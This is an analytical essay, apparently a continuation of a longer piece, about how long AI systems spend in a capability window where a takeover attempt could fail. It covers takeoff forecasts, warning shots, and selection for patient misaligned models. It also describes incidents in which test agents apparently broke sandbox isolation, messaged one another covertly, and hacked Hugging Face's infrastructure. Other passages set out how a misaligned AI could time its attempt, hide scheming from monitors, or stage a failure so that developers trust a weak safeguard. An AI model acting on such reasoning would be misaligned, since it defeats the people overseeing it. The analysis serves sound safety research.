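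Dividing width by rate also assumes the rate is steady. If AIs do more and more of AI research, progress may speed up while they are in the window. Suppose the rate starts at 15 points a year and doubles every six months. A 10-point window that starts immediately would last a little under six months. One that starts 30 points higher would last less than two months, because by then AI would be improving at about 57 points a year.

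Better defenses that the AI knows about move the window to higher capability levels without changing its width. In this example, moving it up by 30 points delays it by almost a year but cuts its duration by two-thirds. People would have longer to prepare, but less time in which an attempt would probably fail.

### Jumping over the window

Developers release models one at a time, so the capability of the best available model rises in steps. If each new model scores 12 points above the last and the window is 10 points wide, one model may fall just short of the window and the next may land beyond it.

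In Epoch's data, the two largest increases in the record score since GPT-4 came in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points in September, and o1 raised it by another 6.0 in December. From then until August 2026, developers raised it eleven times, by an average of 1.8 points and never by more than 3.2. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

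With steps of this size, about five record-setting models would land inside a 10-point window. Models are more likely to skip a narrower window. If successive models were 6.6 points apart and a 2-point window were equally likely to lie anywhere, the chance that no model landed inside it would be about 70%.

The record combines all developers, so its steps look smaller than those of any one company. Google DeepMind's best score rose by 7.2 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro that November. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only 12 days earlier. If only one developer's AIs are misaligned, that developer's steps determine whether a misaligned AI falls in the capability range.

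Faster progress also widens the capability gap between successive record-setting models, unless developers release models more often. If a model sets a new record every seven weeks, successive records are about 2 points apart when progress is 15 points a year and about 8 points apart when it is 60. A 5-point window would contain two or three of these models at the slower rate and might contain none at the faster one.

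An unreleased model might fall within this capability range even if a developer's released models skip it. Internal models may be ahead of public ones, and a model passes through intermediate levels of ability during training. Whether the unreleased model could attempt a takeover would depend on the tools and network access it had at the time.

Giving a model more computing power at run time also produces intermediate levels of ability. OpenAI released standard and Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same days, and the Pro versions, which use more computing power to answer, scored 1.8 to 3.0 points higher. At 14 points a year, that equals about seven to eleven weeks of progress. Running many copies together may add more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which, according to Anthropic,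 Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder.

A model that is below the capability range on an ordinary computing budget might be inside it on a much larger one. Developers might be able to approach the range in small steps by raising the budget gradually and watching what the model does. But a model that stole computing power, or persuaded its developer to provide more, could cross part of the range without any new training.

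### How fast AI crosses the human range

People who expect a short duration often argue that AI passes through the human range of ability quickly. One reason to think so is the small span between the village idiot and Einstein on Bostrom's scale. Another is that Go programs went from beating some good players to being clearly better than the best living players within months.

*The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made a strong version of this claim. According to the essay, AI far surpasses humans at a task as soon as it can do the task, or very soon after. A reader objected that this was false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and recognizing dogs in pictures.

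One of the essay's defenders conceded that the wording was hyperbolic and gave some dates. Go programs played reasonably well by about 2009, and one far surpassed every human roughly eight years later. Chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s but took about forty years to become far better. Image recognition took around five years, from 2012 to 2017.

The defender still thought something like the original claim was true of narrower tasks. Suppose a job requires spotting dogs with an error rate below 10%, and a skilled person gets 5% wrong. A program with a 15% error rate is useless for this job. Once its error rate falls below 10%, it can do the job faster and more cheaply than any person, and it never gets tired. Although its accuracy improved gradually, it went from useless to preferable in one step.

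Go therefore took months or years, depending on where one starts counting. For takeover, the count starts when the AI's chance of success reaches its break-even probability, which happens much earlier for an AI that would gamble on a 1% chance than for one that needs an 88% chance.

Go may also be a poor guide to takeover because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Self-driving cars took much longer than people expected, partly because they have to handle events that seldom appear in the data. One participant in a discussion of buggy AIs thought that most tasks in taking over the world would be more like driving than like Go. If so, AIs might cross the human range quickly in some skills and slowly in others, and an AI could not carry out a plan that needed all of those skills until the slowest had developed.

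### Wanting to attack and being able to win

The discussion of *The Problem* then turned to whether a few years of roughly human-level AI would make much difference. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought they would, because such AIs would make the importance of AI much more obvious and could do a great deal of alignment research. Researchers could also study them to learn when serious misalignment occurs, and use them for jobs they wouldn't trust a superintelligence to do. He still put the chance of AI takeover at about 35%. One of the essay's critics estimated that three such years would make takeover about three times less likely.

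A defender of the essay replied that people who plan around these years are too confident about what the years will be like. AIs slightly smarter than humans might solve alignment, or researchers might learn to read an AI's thoughts, but the defender expected such hopes to fail together, so having many was less reassuring than it seemed.

Yudkowsky argued that gradual progress would not remove the basic problem. He compared developing AI to raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down the city. Whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, its owners have to rely on what they learned while it was small. He thought the same was true of a hundred dragons with different owners.

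To illustrate this, he supposed that two dozen things change between the stage when people can survive an AI's failure and the stage when they can't. People notice early signs of twelve, and foresee and test for another six. The remaining six take everyone by surprise and defeat a third of the safety measures, and humanity dies. Another participant objected that good safety measures should overlap, so the two-thirds that still worked ought to be enough.

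Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky was conflating the level of ability at which AIs may start wanting to attack people with the level at which they could win. He saw no strong argument that these levels must be close. Individual humans, for example, are smart enough to plot against other people but generally not smart enough to overpower humanity. If AIs became able to win long before they wanted to, people would have highly capable AIs that weren't plotting and could help with alignment. If AIs wanted to attack long before they could win, researchers could study the plotting in weak systems and test remedies. He called these arguments plausible but not very robust.

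He also pointed out that very rapid progress would bring the two levels close together in time. Another participant noted that if AIs start plotting while they are much weaker than the AIs that could win, a remedy that works on them may not work later.

The gap Shlegeris describes can begin far below the window's lower edge, since an AI may want to attack but wait because its odds are poor. Researchers would then have to find its bad aims before it acted on them, perhaps by offering it staged opportunities. They might manage this even if the window were empty. A long duration would not satisfy Yudkowsky, because he doubts that lessons from weaker AIs would still hold once AIs could win. Takeoff speed determines how long people have to learn from weak systems, but the two men disagree mainly about how much people can learn from them.

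### Forecasts of takeoff speed

In an older picture of takeoff, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a single project builds an AI that rapidly improves itself and gains a decisive strategic advantage alone. Such an AI might pass through the capability range before anyone outside the project could respond. Christiano is the best-known defender of a more gradual view. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He still gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

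A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. But Christiano's test measures economic output, and AI ability could grow steadily for years without affecting output much. If superintelligence arrived before companies had made wide use of the weaker systems, takeoff would count as fast by his definition, even if developers had watched those systems improve in small steps. Since output has not yet begun to double this quickly, the rates measured so far may describe only the period before takeoff.

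Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, defined takeoff by the share of work that AI can do. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he estimated how long it would take to go from AIs that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AIs that could do all of them, and made a separate estimate for AI research alone. These older forecasts all assume that human-level AI arrives by 2100.

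| Time from 20% to 100% | Chance for cognitive tasks in the whole economy | Chance for AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson expects the whole-economy takeoff to be faster because he expects AI to automate AI research first. By the time AIs can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, they would already be doing a larger share of AI research, so they would become able to do the remaining tasks sooner.

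Progress can be gradual and still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares Davidson's forecast to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but steep. The review describes AI going from being able to do 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years, then becoming significantly superhuman within another year. If the window covered a quarter of those three years, it would last nine months. However, Davidson's model doesn't specify when in this period an AI would find an attempt worthwhile, and the window might also start before the period or end after it.

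The words "fast" and "slow" are too vague to capture many of these differences. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen lists them among the widely used AI safety concepts he considers bad, because he finds them very unclear. Someone who expects a three-year takeoff could call it slow because the improvement is continuous, or fast because governments often need longer than that to pass a law.

### When one developer is far ahead

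*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress is gradual, which might seem to keep rivals close behind. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would become able to take over.

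He rated countries' military strength on the scale used for chess players, and claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had a 400-point lead (about a 90% chance of winning) over the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, a single warship of a new type could defeat a whole fleet of the type it replaced. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

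Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even with spies in the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo thought a leading AI company could keep its discoveries secret while using the ones everyone else published, so its lead would grow even if the rest of the world combined was making more discoveries.

Kokotajlo later added a note to the post saying that the argument contained a big mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart move farther apart as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the first car's lead in seconds shrinks. Published research acts like the wind, so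 if a project makes only a small part of the world's progress, its lead in time shrinks as that progress speeds up.

He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He still thought one actor could get far enough ahead, for example if a single company did about 30% of the strategically important research. He also noted that a company wouldn't need to defeat the US government in a war if it could use advanced technology to gain control of the government through lobbying and activism.

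The correction matters because the defenses against a leading AI consist partly of other companies' AIs. At 15 points a year, a three-month lead is about 4 points on the index, so rivals would enter a 10-point window while the leader was still in it. At 60 points a year, the same lead is 15 points, and the leader could pass through the whole window before any rival entered it. But if faster progress also cut the lead to three weeks, as the corrected argument suggests it might, the leader would be only about 3.5 points ahead. Faster progress shortens the leader's time in the window either way, but it leaves the leader facing much weaker rivals only if the leader keeps its lead in time.

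### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can make the window last longer by slowing down while their best systems are inside it. Halving the pace from 15 points a year would make a 10-point window last sixteen months instead of eight. Pausing for six months inside the window, with no other change in pace, would make it last fourteen months. A six-month pause before the window would delay its start but not lengthen it, unless progress was slower afterwards.

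*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some time now to have more later. To do this, developers would have to know when to slow down. Without a measure of takeover ability, they might slow down too early and use up public patience, or continue until the AI had already passed the upper edge of the range.

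A pause can also lead to a larger jump in capability when it ends, because chips and research ideas may continue to accumulate while training is stopped. If six months of progress at 15 points a year arrived in one new model, that model would score 7.5 points above its predecessor and could skip a 5-point window. To avoid this, developers would have to return to full speed gradually or limit the growth in computing power during the pause.

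A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and many co-authors, therefore proposes that the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence. According to a Lawfare podcast, the two countries would be highly transparent about their AI research so that neither felt forced to race. Pauses of a few weeks, like those some developers made in 2026, would add little to an eight-month window but could considerably lengthen a two-month one.

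Slowing AI progress may also change when a misaligned AI decides to act. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success now, expects progress to raise this to 80% in a year, and has a 35% chance of remaining undiscovered until then. Waiting gives it a 28% chance of success, so it waits. If developers halve the pace, its chance after a year is only 50% on the success curve used earlier. Waiting then gives it a 17.5% chance, so it would attempt a takeover immediately, with an 80% chance of failing. A slowdown could therefore widen the window as well as make AIs cross it more slowly.

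## Whether failed attempts would be seen, and what they would show

A long window gives people more time to see a takeover attempt fail. Whether they see a failure before an attempt succeeds also depends on how often misaligned AIs try, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how many failures people recognize.

### From duration to visible failures

An illustration with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose misaligned AIs make two takeover attempts a year on average, at random times, and people notice half of the attempts that fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, successes come at an average rate of 2p a year and noticed failures at a rate of 1 − p. In a window lasting T years, the chance that a noticed failure comes before any success is

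(1 − p) / (1 + p) × (1 − exp(−(1 + p)T))

The first part is the chance that a noticed failure would come before a success if the attempts went on indefinitely. The second is the chance that either happens before the window ends.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Duration of the window | Noticed failure comes first | Success comes first | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 months | 37% | 4% | 59% |
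| 5% | 3 years | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| 40% | 6 months | 22% | 29% | 50% |
| 40% | 3 years | 42% | 56% | 1% |

If attempts rarely succeed, a three-year window makes a warning very likely. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, the longer window raises the chance of a warning to only 42% and makes it more likely than not that AIs take over without one. So a long window helps only if attempts come while success is unlikely. If half of all failures are noticed, a successful attempt is more likely to come before a noticed failure whenever each attempt has more than a one-in-three chance of success, however long the window lasts.

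AIs that judge their odds well would therefore give little warning. In this illustration, if an AI knows its chances and acts only when they are at least 56%, people would have at most a 28% chance of noticing a failed attempt before a takeover succeeds. If an overconfident AI acted when its real chance was 10%, people's chance of noticing a failure first would rise to about 82%, given a long enough window. The most useful warnings would come from AIs that misjudge their chances, like the ones that move first in titotal's simulations.

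People also need time to respond to a warning. Suppose a response takes a year, attempts continue at the same rate in the meantime, and people have to finish before AIs reach the upper edge of the window. In a three-year window, the chance that people get a warning and then a full year without a takeover is 72% if 5% of attempts succeed and 18% if 40% do. A six-month window would always be too short for them to finish.

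### Christiano's smaller failures

Christiano replied to Kokotajlo that requiring a warning shot to change the minds of more than half of the relevant skeptics set a high bar. He thought COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for existential risk from pandemics, and that by this definition there might never be another warning shot for any existential risk.

By a more ordinary standard, Christiano expected plenty of warnings. He predicted that many AI systems would fail on a large scale in ways that look malicious, and then cover it up. AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. Such failures would stay rare as a share of all AI use, but occasional prominent cases would convince most people that there was a serious problem. Many people would then work on it, because they would need to solve it to make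 AI useful.

An AI could commit lesser unauthorized harms, such as embezzlement and threats, long before it had any reason to attempt a takeover, so Christiano's forecast doesn't require a wide window, though it does require misaligned AIs to want different things. He gave perhaps a 10–20% chance that they would all want to take over, in which case a failed takeover would be the only frightening event anyone could see. He thought it much more likely that people would gradually eliminate the other failures until only the patient, treacherous ones were left. Whether the earlier failures had served as a warning would then depend on how far people were willing to generalize from them.

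Kokotajlo answered that skeptics would dismiss an embezzling AI as an isolated case, far short of taking over the world. But he conceded that his definition was unfair because it counted only single events. A series of minor failures could convince most skeptics just as well, and he now thought this was much more likely.

An AI with unusual values might also reveal them without breaking any rules. If it were too weak to take over, it could promote its values by writing essays, making videos, or subtly taking them for granted in conversations with millions of users. For many such AIs, this might work better than staying silent in the hope of taking over later, and people could notice it more easily. The usual reply is that developers would train AIs to stop doing this, leaving the ones whose influence nobody notices and the ones that wait.

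### Selection for patience

Ajeya Cotra describes how training could have this effect in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex by rewarding behavior that human reviewers approve of. Alex learns to do whatever earns the most reward, which usually means being helpful but sometimes means deceiving the reviewers. Suppose Alex then misjudges its chances, and Magma catches it planning violence or bypassing the company's security. Magma would probably give large negative rewards for what Alex did, search its records for similar behavior, and invent situations that might provoke the same behavior so that it could penalize that too.

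Cotra expects these measures to greatly reduce the bad behavior that Magma can detect. But Magma can penalize only what it catches while it still controls the rewards, and after a quick and successful coup, Alex would control them. The training would therefore teach Alex to avoid anything that people might later punish, but leave a successful coup as attractive as before. Cotra assumes that Magma makes only a naive safety effort, so her argument applies less to a developer that finds out why Alex misbehaved and changes Alex's aims.

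In an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith makes a similar point about lying. A model penalized for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect, and it may even learn from the training which lies those are.

The same selection can happen among many models. Suppose developers have 100 misaligned models, of which 80 are impulsive and 20 are patient. Each round of testing catches 90% of the impulsive ones and 5% of the patient ones, and developers remove every model they catch. The first round catches 73 models, the second about eight, and the third fewer than two. About 17 misaligned models remain, nearly all of them patient, even though testing now finds almost no misbehavior.

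Removing the impulsive models therefore narrows the window. People would see fewer failed attempts, and the first attempt would be more likely to succeed. Removing them is still worthwhile, because an impulsive model might succeed by luck or help a patient one. Selection would also be weaker if retraining changed a model's goals as well as its visible behavior. Carlsmith notes that people may get better at detecting bad behavior while AIs get better at hiding it.

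### What weak systems can teach about strong ones

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a pessimistic view in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't claim to know whether more alarming events will come, but they expect any warning to come from an AI much weaker than one that could take over, because a superintelligence would not make a mistake clumsy enough to let people stop it. They also don't expect the damage an AI does to grow in proportion to its ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

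Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could learn much from a failed takeover attempt. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and worked out how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. They could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft, and six of the seven Apollo missions that later tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behavior becomes rare and never finds out what went wrong inside it.

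Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, expects failures to be more visible and more instructive. Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing a weak AI to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted to rule the country. They consider this a poor test because the townspeople can still beat Bob up if he abuses his power. Barak replied that AI developers will deal with many generations of Bobs, who will work as interns, then managers, and then perhaps real mayors and governors. He argues that disaster could come without warning only if every one of these AIs hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in its other work.

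Barak found this very unlikely. He thought any tendency to act covertly would change gradually from one generation of models to the next, so people would see increasingly large failures. He allowed that they might explain these failures away, but wrote that humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all."

Barak's argument is strongest if each misaligned AI wants something for itself. Another participant asked what would happen if scheming AIs were such close allies that an early model didn't care whether it or a much later one took over. The early model could then wait, and models of its generation might show no sign of their aims. Barak agreed that collusion is among the hardest cases to study, but thought researchers could learn useful things about it from current models.

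The same participant described a situation in which gradual progress would not be enough. Suppose AIs above ability level X can reliably hide their scheming, and AIs can take over together at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can study only the schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because AIs that are bad at hiding differ in important ways from those that are good at it. Near X, researchers might not be able to tell whether a remedy had stopped an AI from scheming or made it slightly better at hiding. One way around this would be to create schemers whose goals differ from one another's, since they would have more reason to take risks or accept deals.

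Matthew Barnett objects to the idea that people have to get alignment right on the first try. He thinks this is wrong if it means that the first general AI will kill everyone if misaligned, because the first general systems will probably be too weak. Current models are already fairly general and can't take over. If the idea refers to the last system built before AIs could disempower humanity, he thinks "last try" would be a better name. By then people would have aligned, or failed to align, many weaker systems, and would know more about how hard the problem is. AIs would also have done much of the research, so the try might not be humanity's.

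Barnett is right that the critical system will have many predecessors, but calling it the last try doesn't make the earlier ones informative. A student who has passed twenty arithmetic tests may still fail the first one on calculus. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree to call it the last try and still say that no earlier try reproduced its conditions.

Carlsmith's report takes a position between these views. He expects that if alignment proves to be a serious problem, people will probably see and correct power-seeking in fairly weak systems, partly because such systems are bad at predicting what they can get away with. He thinks people should be very worried if early agents lie, break out of contained environments or seize resources. He would prefer such failures to come early, when they are easier to control and leave more time to respond. But he notes that the most worrying behavior, acting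 aligned during training while planning to seek power afterwards, requires an AI to already understand people and its own situation fairly well. The most relevant warnings may therefore come too late for people to make full use of them.

Carlsmith also discusses a more hopeful argument that Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made in 2020. Garfinkel reasoned that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and would hopefully not keep building systems that fail in the same horrible way. Carlsmith thinks relying on this is overoptimistic. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and more capable AIs will produce fewer warnings even if nobody has fixed their aims. People might then conclude that earlier AIs failed because they were stupid, and that greater intelligence had fixed the problem.

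### What a failure has to share with the later danger

The weak AI that fails and the strong AI that could win will always differ in some ways. One critic of Yudkowsky's argument compared this to building a machine in America and shipping it to Australia, where it will usually still work because the differences between the two places don't affect how it runs. Whether a failure is good evidence about a later danger depends on whether the two cases share the features that matter for what people want to learn.

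Researchers can learn whether a training method produces bad aims from an AI that isn't very capable, as long as it was trained in much the same way. If an auditor caught an AI accountant knowingly stealing money and hiding the theft, that would be strong evidence that its training failed to make it honest. It would be weak evidence that monitoring would catch a more capable AI, because one trained in the same way might have noticed the auditor.

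To test whether its monitors would catch a later AI, a developer needs an AI that is about as good at hiding. Catching a weak AI copying itself to an outside server shows that the monitors work against an AI that didn't anticipate them. The developer could learn more from an AI that knew about the monitors, tried to evade them and still failed. Even then, a later AI could study the failure and avoid the same mistake.

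An AI that behaves well because it knows it would lose behaves the same as one that has no wish for power. To learn whether an AI would attempt a takeover if it could win, people need to see what it does when it believes it could win, which is hard to arrange. Researchers can try to convince it that a staged opportunity is real, but a more capable AI is more likely to see through the staging, and then its good behavior shows mainly that it recognized the test.

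The AI's reason for acting also matters, but observers may not be able to tell whether an AI that broke into a computer was seeking control or only a better score on a test. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of incidents from May to September 2026, separates the evidence about who acted from the evidence about why, and calls the systems deviant because "criminal" would assume intent. People who mistake a blunder for a takeover attempt may defend against a plot that doesn't exist, while those who make the opposite mistake may fix a bug and leave the AI's aims in place.

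A misaligned AI could also stage a failure, like the AI in Bostrom's example that malfunctions on purpose. It might make a feeble attempt that a weak safeguard appears to stop, so that its developers use the safeguard on stronger models. Developers could check for this by repeating the test without the safeguard. If the attempt still fails, the safeguard wasn't what stopped it. But an AI that suspects such a comparison could adjust its behavior to make the safeguard look effective.

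### Whether people would act on a warning

Even a clear failure may not lead to a useful response. By August 2025, researchers had reported warning signs such as models cheating and trying to escape in laboratory tests. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reaction as more or less a collective shrug, though they wrote this before the larger incidents of 2026. They expect people to get used to each step, so that AIs trying a little harder to escape won't be news.

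People might also draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that this proved the need for better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could argue that a smarter AI would have noticed the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19, even though experts had not ruled out a laboratory leak. They find a more encouraging precedent in the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The United States toppled the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one.

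*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight criteria an event would have to meet to lead to effective action. It has to be likely enough to happen, early enough for a response to matter, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a suitable policy has to be ready.

The post applies seven of these criteria to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, leaving out policy readiness because it depends little on the event. A pandemic would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never establish that AI helped cause it, and people might want more AI to fight it. A cyberattack might be easier to trace to AI, but after years of such attacks it might not surprise anyone. According to the post, it is quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response.

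The paper leaves rogue AI systems for future research, but a failed takeover by one would probably do better on some of the criteria. People would find it easier to blame AI if an AI had chosen the target itself, and harder to see the event as a reason to build more capable AI. The main uncertainties are whether the attempt would come early enough and whether anyone could prove what the AI intended. An attempt that the developer stopped within a minute might meet none of the emotional criteria, even if it gave researchers excellent evidence.

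Competition could weaken the response too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which each developer compares the value of leading with the value of following. A disaster harms both developers equally whichever of them causes it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. A warning shot that makes disaster look worse therefore doesn't reduce the pressure to deploy first, and it increases that pressure if each developer believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. The paper concludes that a warning would help only if it were severe enough to change what the developers stand to gain or lose, for example through liability rules.

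That conclusion depends on one of the developers going ahead. If a warning persuaded both that they could stop together and verify that the other had stopped, they would compare the race with no race, and the harm from a disaster would no longer cancel out of the comparison. Carlsmith worries that there will be too many actors for this, some with lower estimates of the risk and some willing to accept it for profit or power. He compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions continued. He grants that the damage from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace, and that a developer can withdraw a product quickly.

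Preparation would shorten the response. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that governments write emergency plans, including for a loss of control, because very rapid progress would leave them less time to adapt. In the earlier illustration with a three-year window and attempts that succeed 40% of the time, cutting the response time from a year to three months would raise the chance of responding in time from 18% to 34%.

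### An early-warning model

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has tried to work out how much warning people could get from ordinary misbehavior. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* divides the AI labor used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative pools. Uncooperative labor is misbehavior that tends to produce more of itself in later systems, for example by making them harder to oversee. People and cooperative AIs create some of it by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and uncooperative AIs create the rest.

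Monitoring and evasion develop alongside these pools. If m is the stock of monitoring methods and e is the stock of ways in which misbehavior escapes them, the share of misbehavior that people can observe is

m / (m + e)

EleutherAI's central estimate is that 5% of AI labor is uncooperative today and people observe half of that labor, which gives a visible rate of 2.5%. If the true rate doubled to 10% while the observed share fell to a quarter, the visible rate would still be 2.5%. Such exact cancellation is uncommon in the simulations. Uncooperative AIs need time operating before they can develop new ways to hide, and systems are already becoming harder to monitor for other reasons, so the AIs' own efforts make little difference at first. When the true rate rises, visible misbehavior therefore usually rises too, but by less.

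In the central case of EleutherAI's simulation, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. When it varied the uncertain inputs, 35% of the simulated futures ended well. It then tested how well it could predict the outcome from whether visible misbehavior was above or below today's level.

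| Visible misbehavior | Chance of a good outcome when AI and human labor contribute equally to AI development | Chance of a good outcome when AI labor contributes five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| At or below today's level | 60% | 79% |
| Above today's level | 29% | 22% |

A low reading multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about three at the earlier point and by about seven at the later one, so the more informative reading comes when AIs are already doing most of the work. But every good future in the simulations had a bad counterpart whose level of visible misbehavior stayed within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely. EleutherAI concludes that "a clean record never certifies safety." A bad record is more conclusive, since if people can see that 20% of AI labor is uncooperative, the true share must be above 10%.

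These results are mainly useful for showing how a warning could work. The model assumes that all of today's misbehavior can reproduce itself, which EleutherAI says is not true yet. If only a tenth of it ever could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. But *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion post, reports that making uncooperative labor only 3–4% better at reproducing itself leads to a full takeover. Its author doesn't put much weight on the predictions for this reason.

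The companion post proposes keeping AI development in a green zone, where cooperative AIs dominate and measurements are reliable. Entering the surrounding orange zone would trigger corrective action before development reached a red zone, where measurements might no longer work. The scheme needs a safe starting point because it isn't designed to detect AIs that are already strong enough to corrupt it.

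Patient AIs are the hardest case for this scheme too. People who saw a random tenth of all misbehavior could still track its growth, but a patient AI makes the sample unrepresentative by behaving well until it finds a rare opportunity with a large payoff and little chance of discovery. The post suggests that such AIs could do little damage to monitoring research while they are few, since sabotaging one project in fifty would seldom prevent a discovery, though it acknowledges that this answer is not airtight.

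EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends saving old models and testing them again with newer tools. If each new tool finds more misbehavior in the same old model, the original tests missed a lot. A rising count could also come from more false alarms, though, so researchers would have to track those too. If the count stops rising, researchers have probably found most of the misbehavior, unless the tools themselves have stopped improving. Retesting has an advantage over waiting for failures because it may reveal hidden misbehavior in a model too weak to do much harm. But the results come late, and people most need to know about the newest model.

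### What an absence of failures shows

Seeing no failed attempts is more reassuring the more of them people would have seen if the AIs were misaligned. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the leading AIs are misaligned, and that misaligned AIs would make attempts at the rate in the first illustration, each with a 5% chance of success. After three years with no takeover and no noticed failure, the probability of misalignment would fall from 50% to about 4%. After six such months, it would fall only to 37%.

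If misaligned AIs would wait until they were almost certain to win, none would attempt a takeover in this capability range, and people would see no failures whether or not AIs were misaligned. The probability of misalignment would then stay at 50% no matter how long people went without seeing a failure. Someone unsure whether misaligned AIs would be impulsive or patient should end up with a probability between those for the two cases. If the initial 50% is split evenly between impulsive and patient AIs, three years without a visible failure reduce the total to about 34%, nearly all of it for patient AIs.

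These calculations also assume that the AIs are inside the window. If they are below its lower edge, the absence of attempts is almost no evidence about their aims. Nobody knows where that edge is, so people could easily mistake AIs that are still too weak to attempt a takeover for safe ones.

Carlsmith thinks the period in which AIs seek power openly could be "quite short, or even non-existent." He suggests that an AI must understand how power would help it later before it wants power for its usefulness, and how people would respond to its actions before it can avoid getting caught. If these kinds of understanding are closely related, an AI might acquire the second soon after the first, even if its general ability grew slowly.

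## What real incidents and tests show about where current systems stand

During 2026, AI agents (systems that work through long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) repeatedly broke into computers they weren't authorized to access. Most were taking tests of their hacking ability at the time. Such an incident is a failed takeover attempt only if the agent acted partly because it expected to gain lasting control, so the agents' goals matter as much as the damage they did.

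### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and roughly 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

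The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of this to a research model that it never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with reduced safeguards so that the test would measure its full hacking ability.

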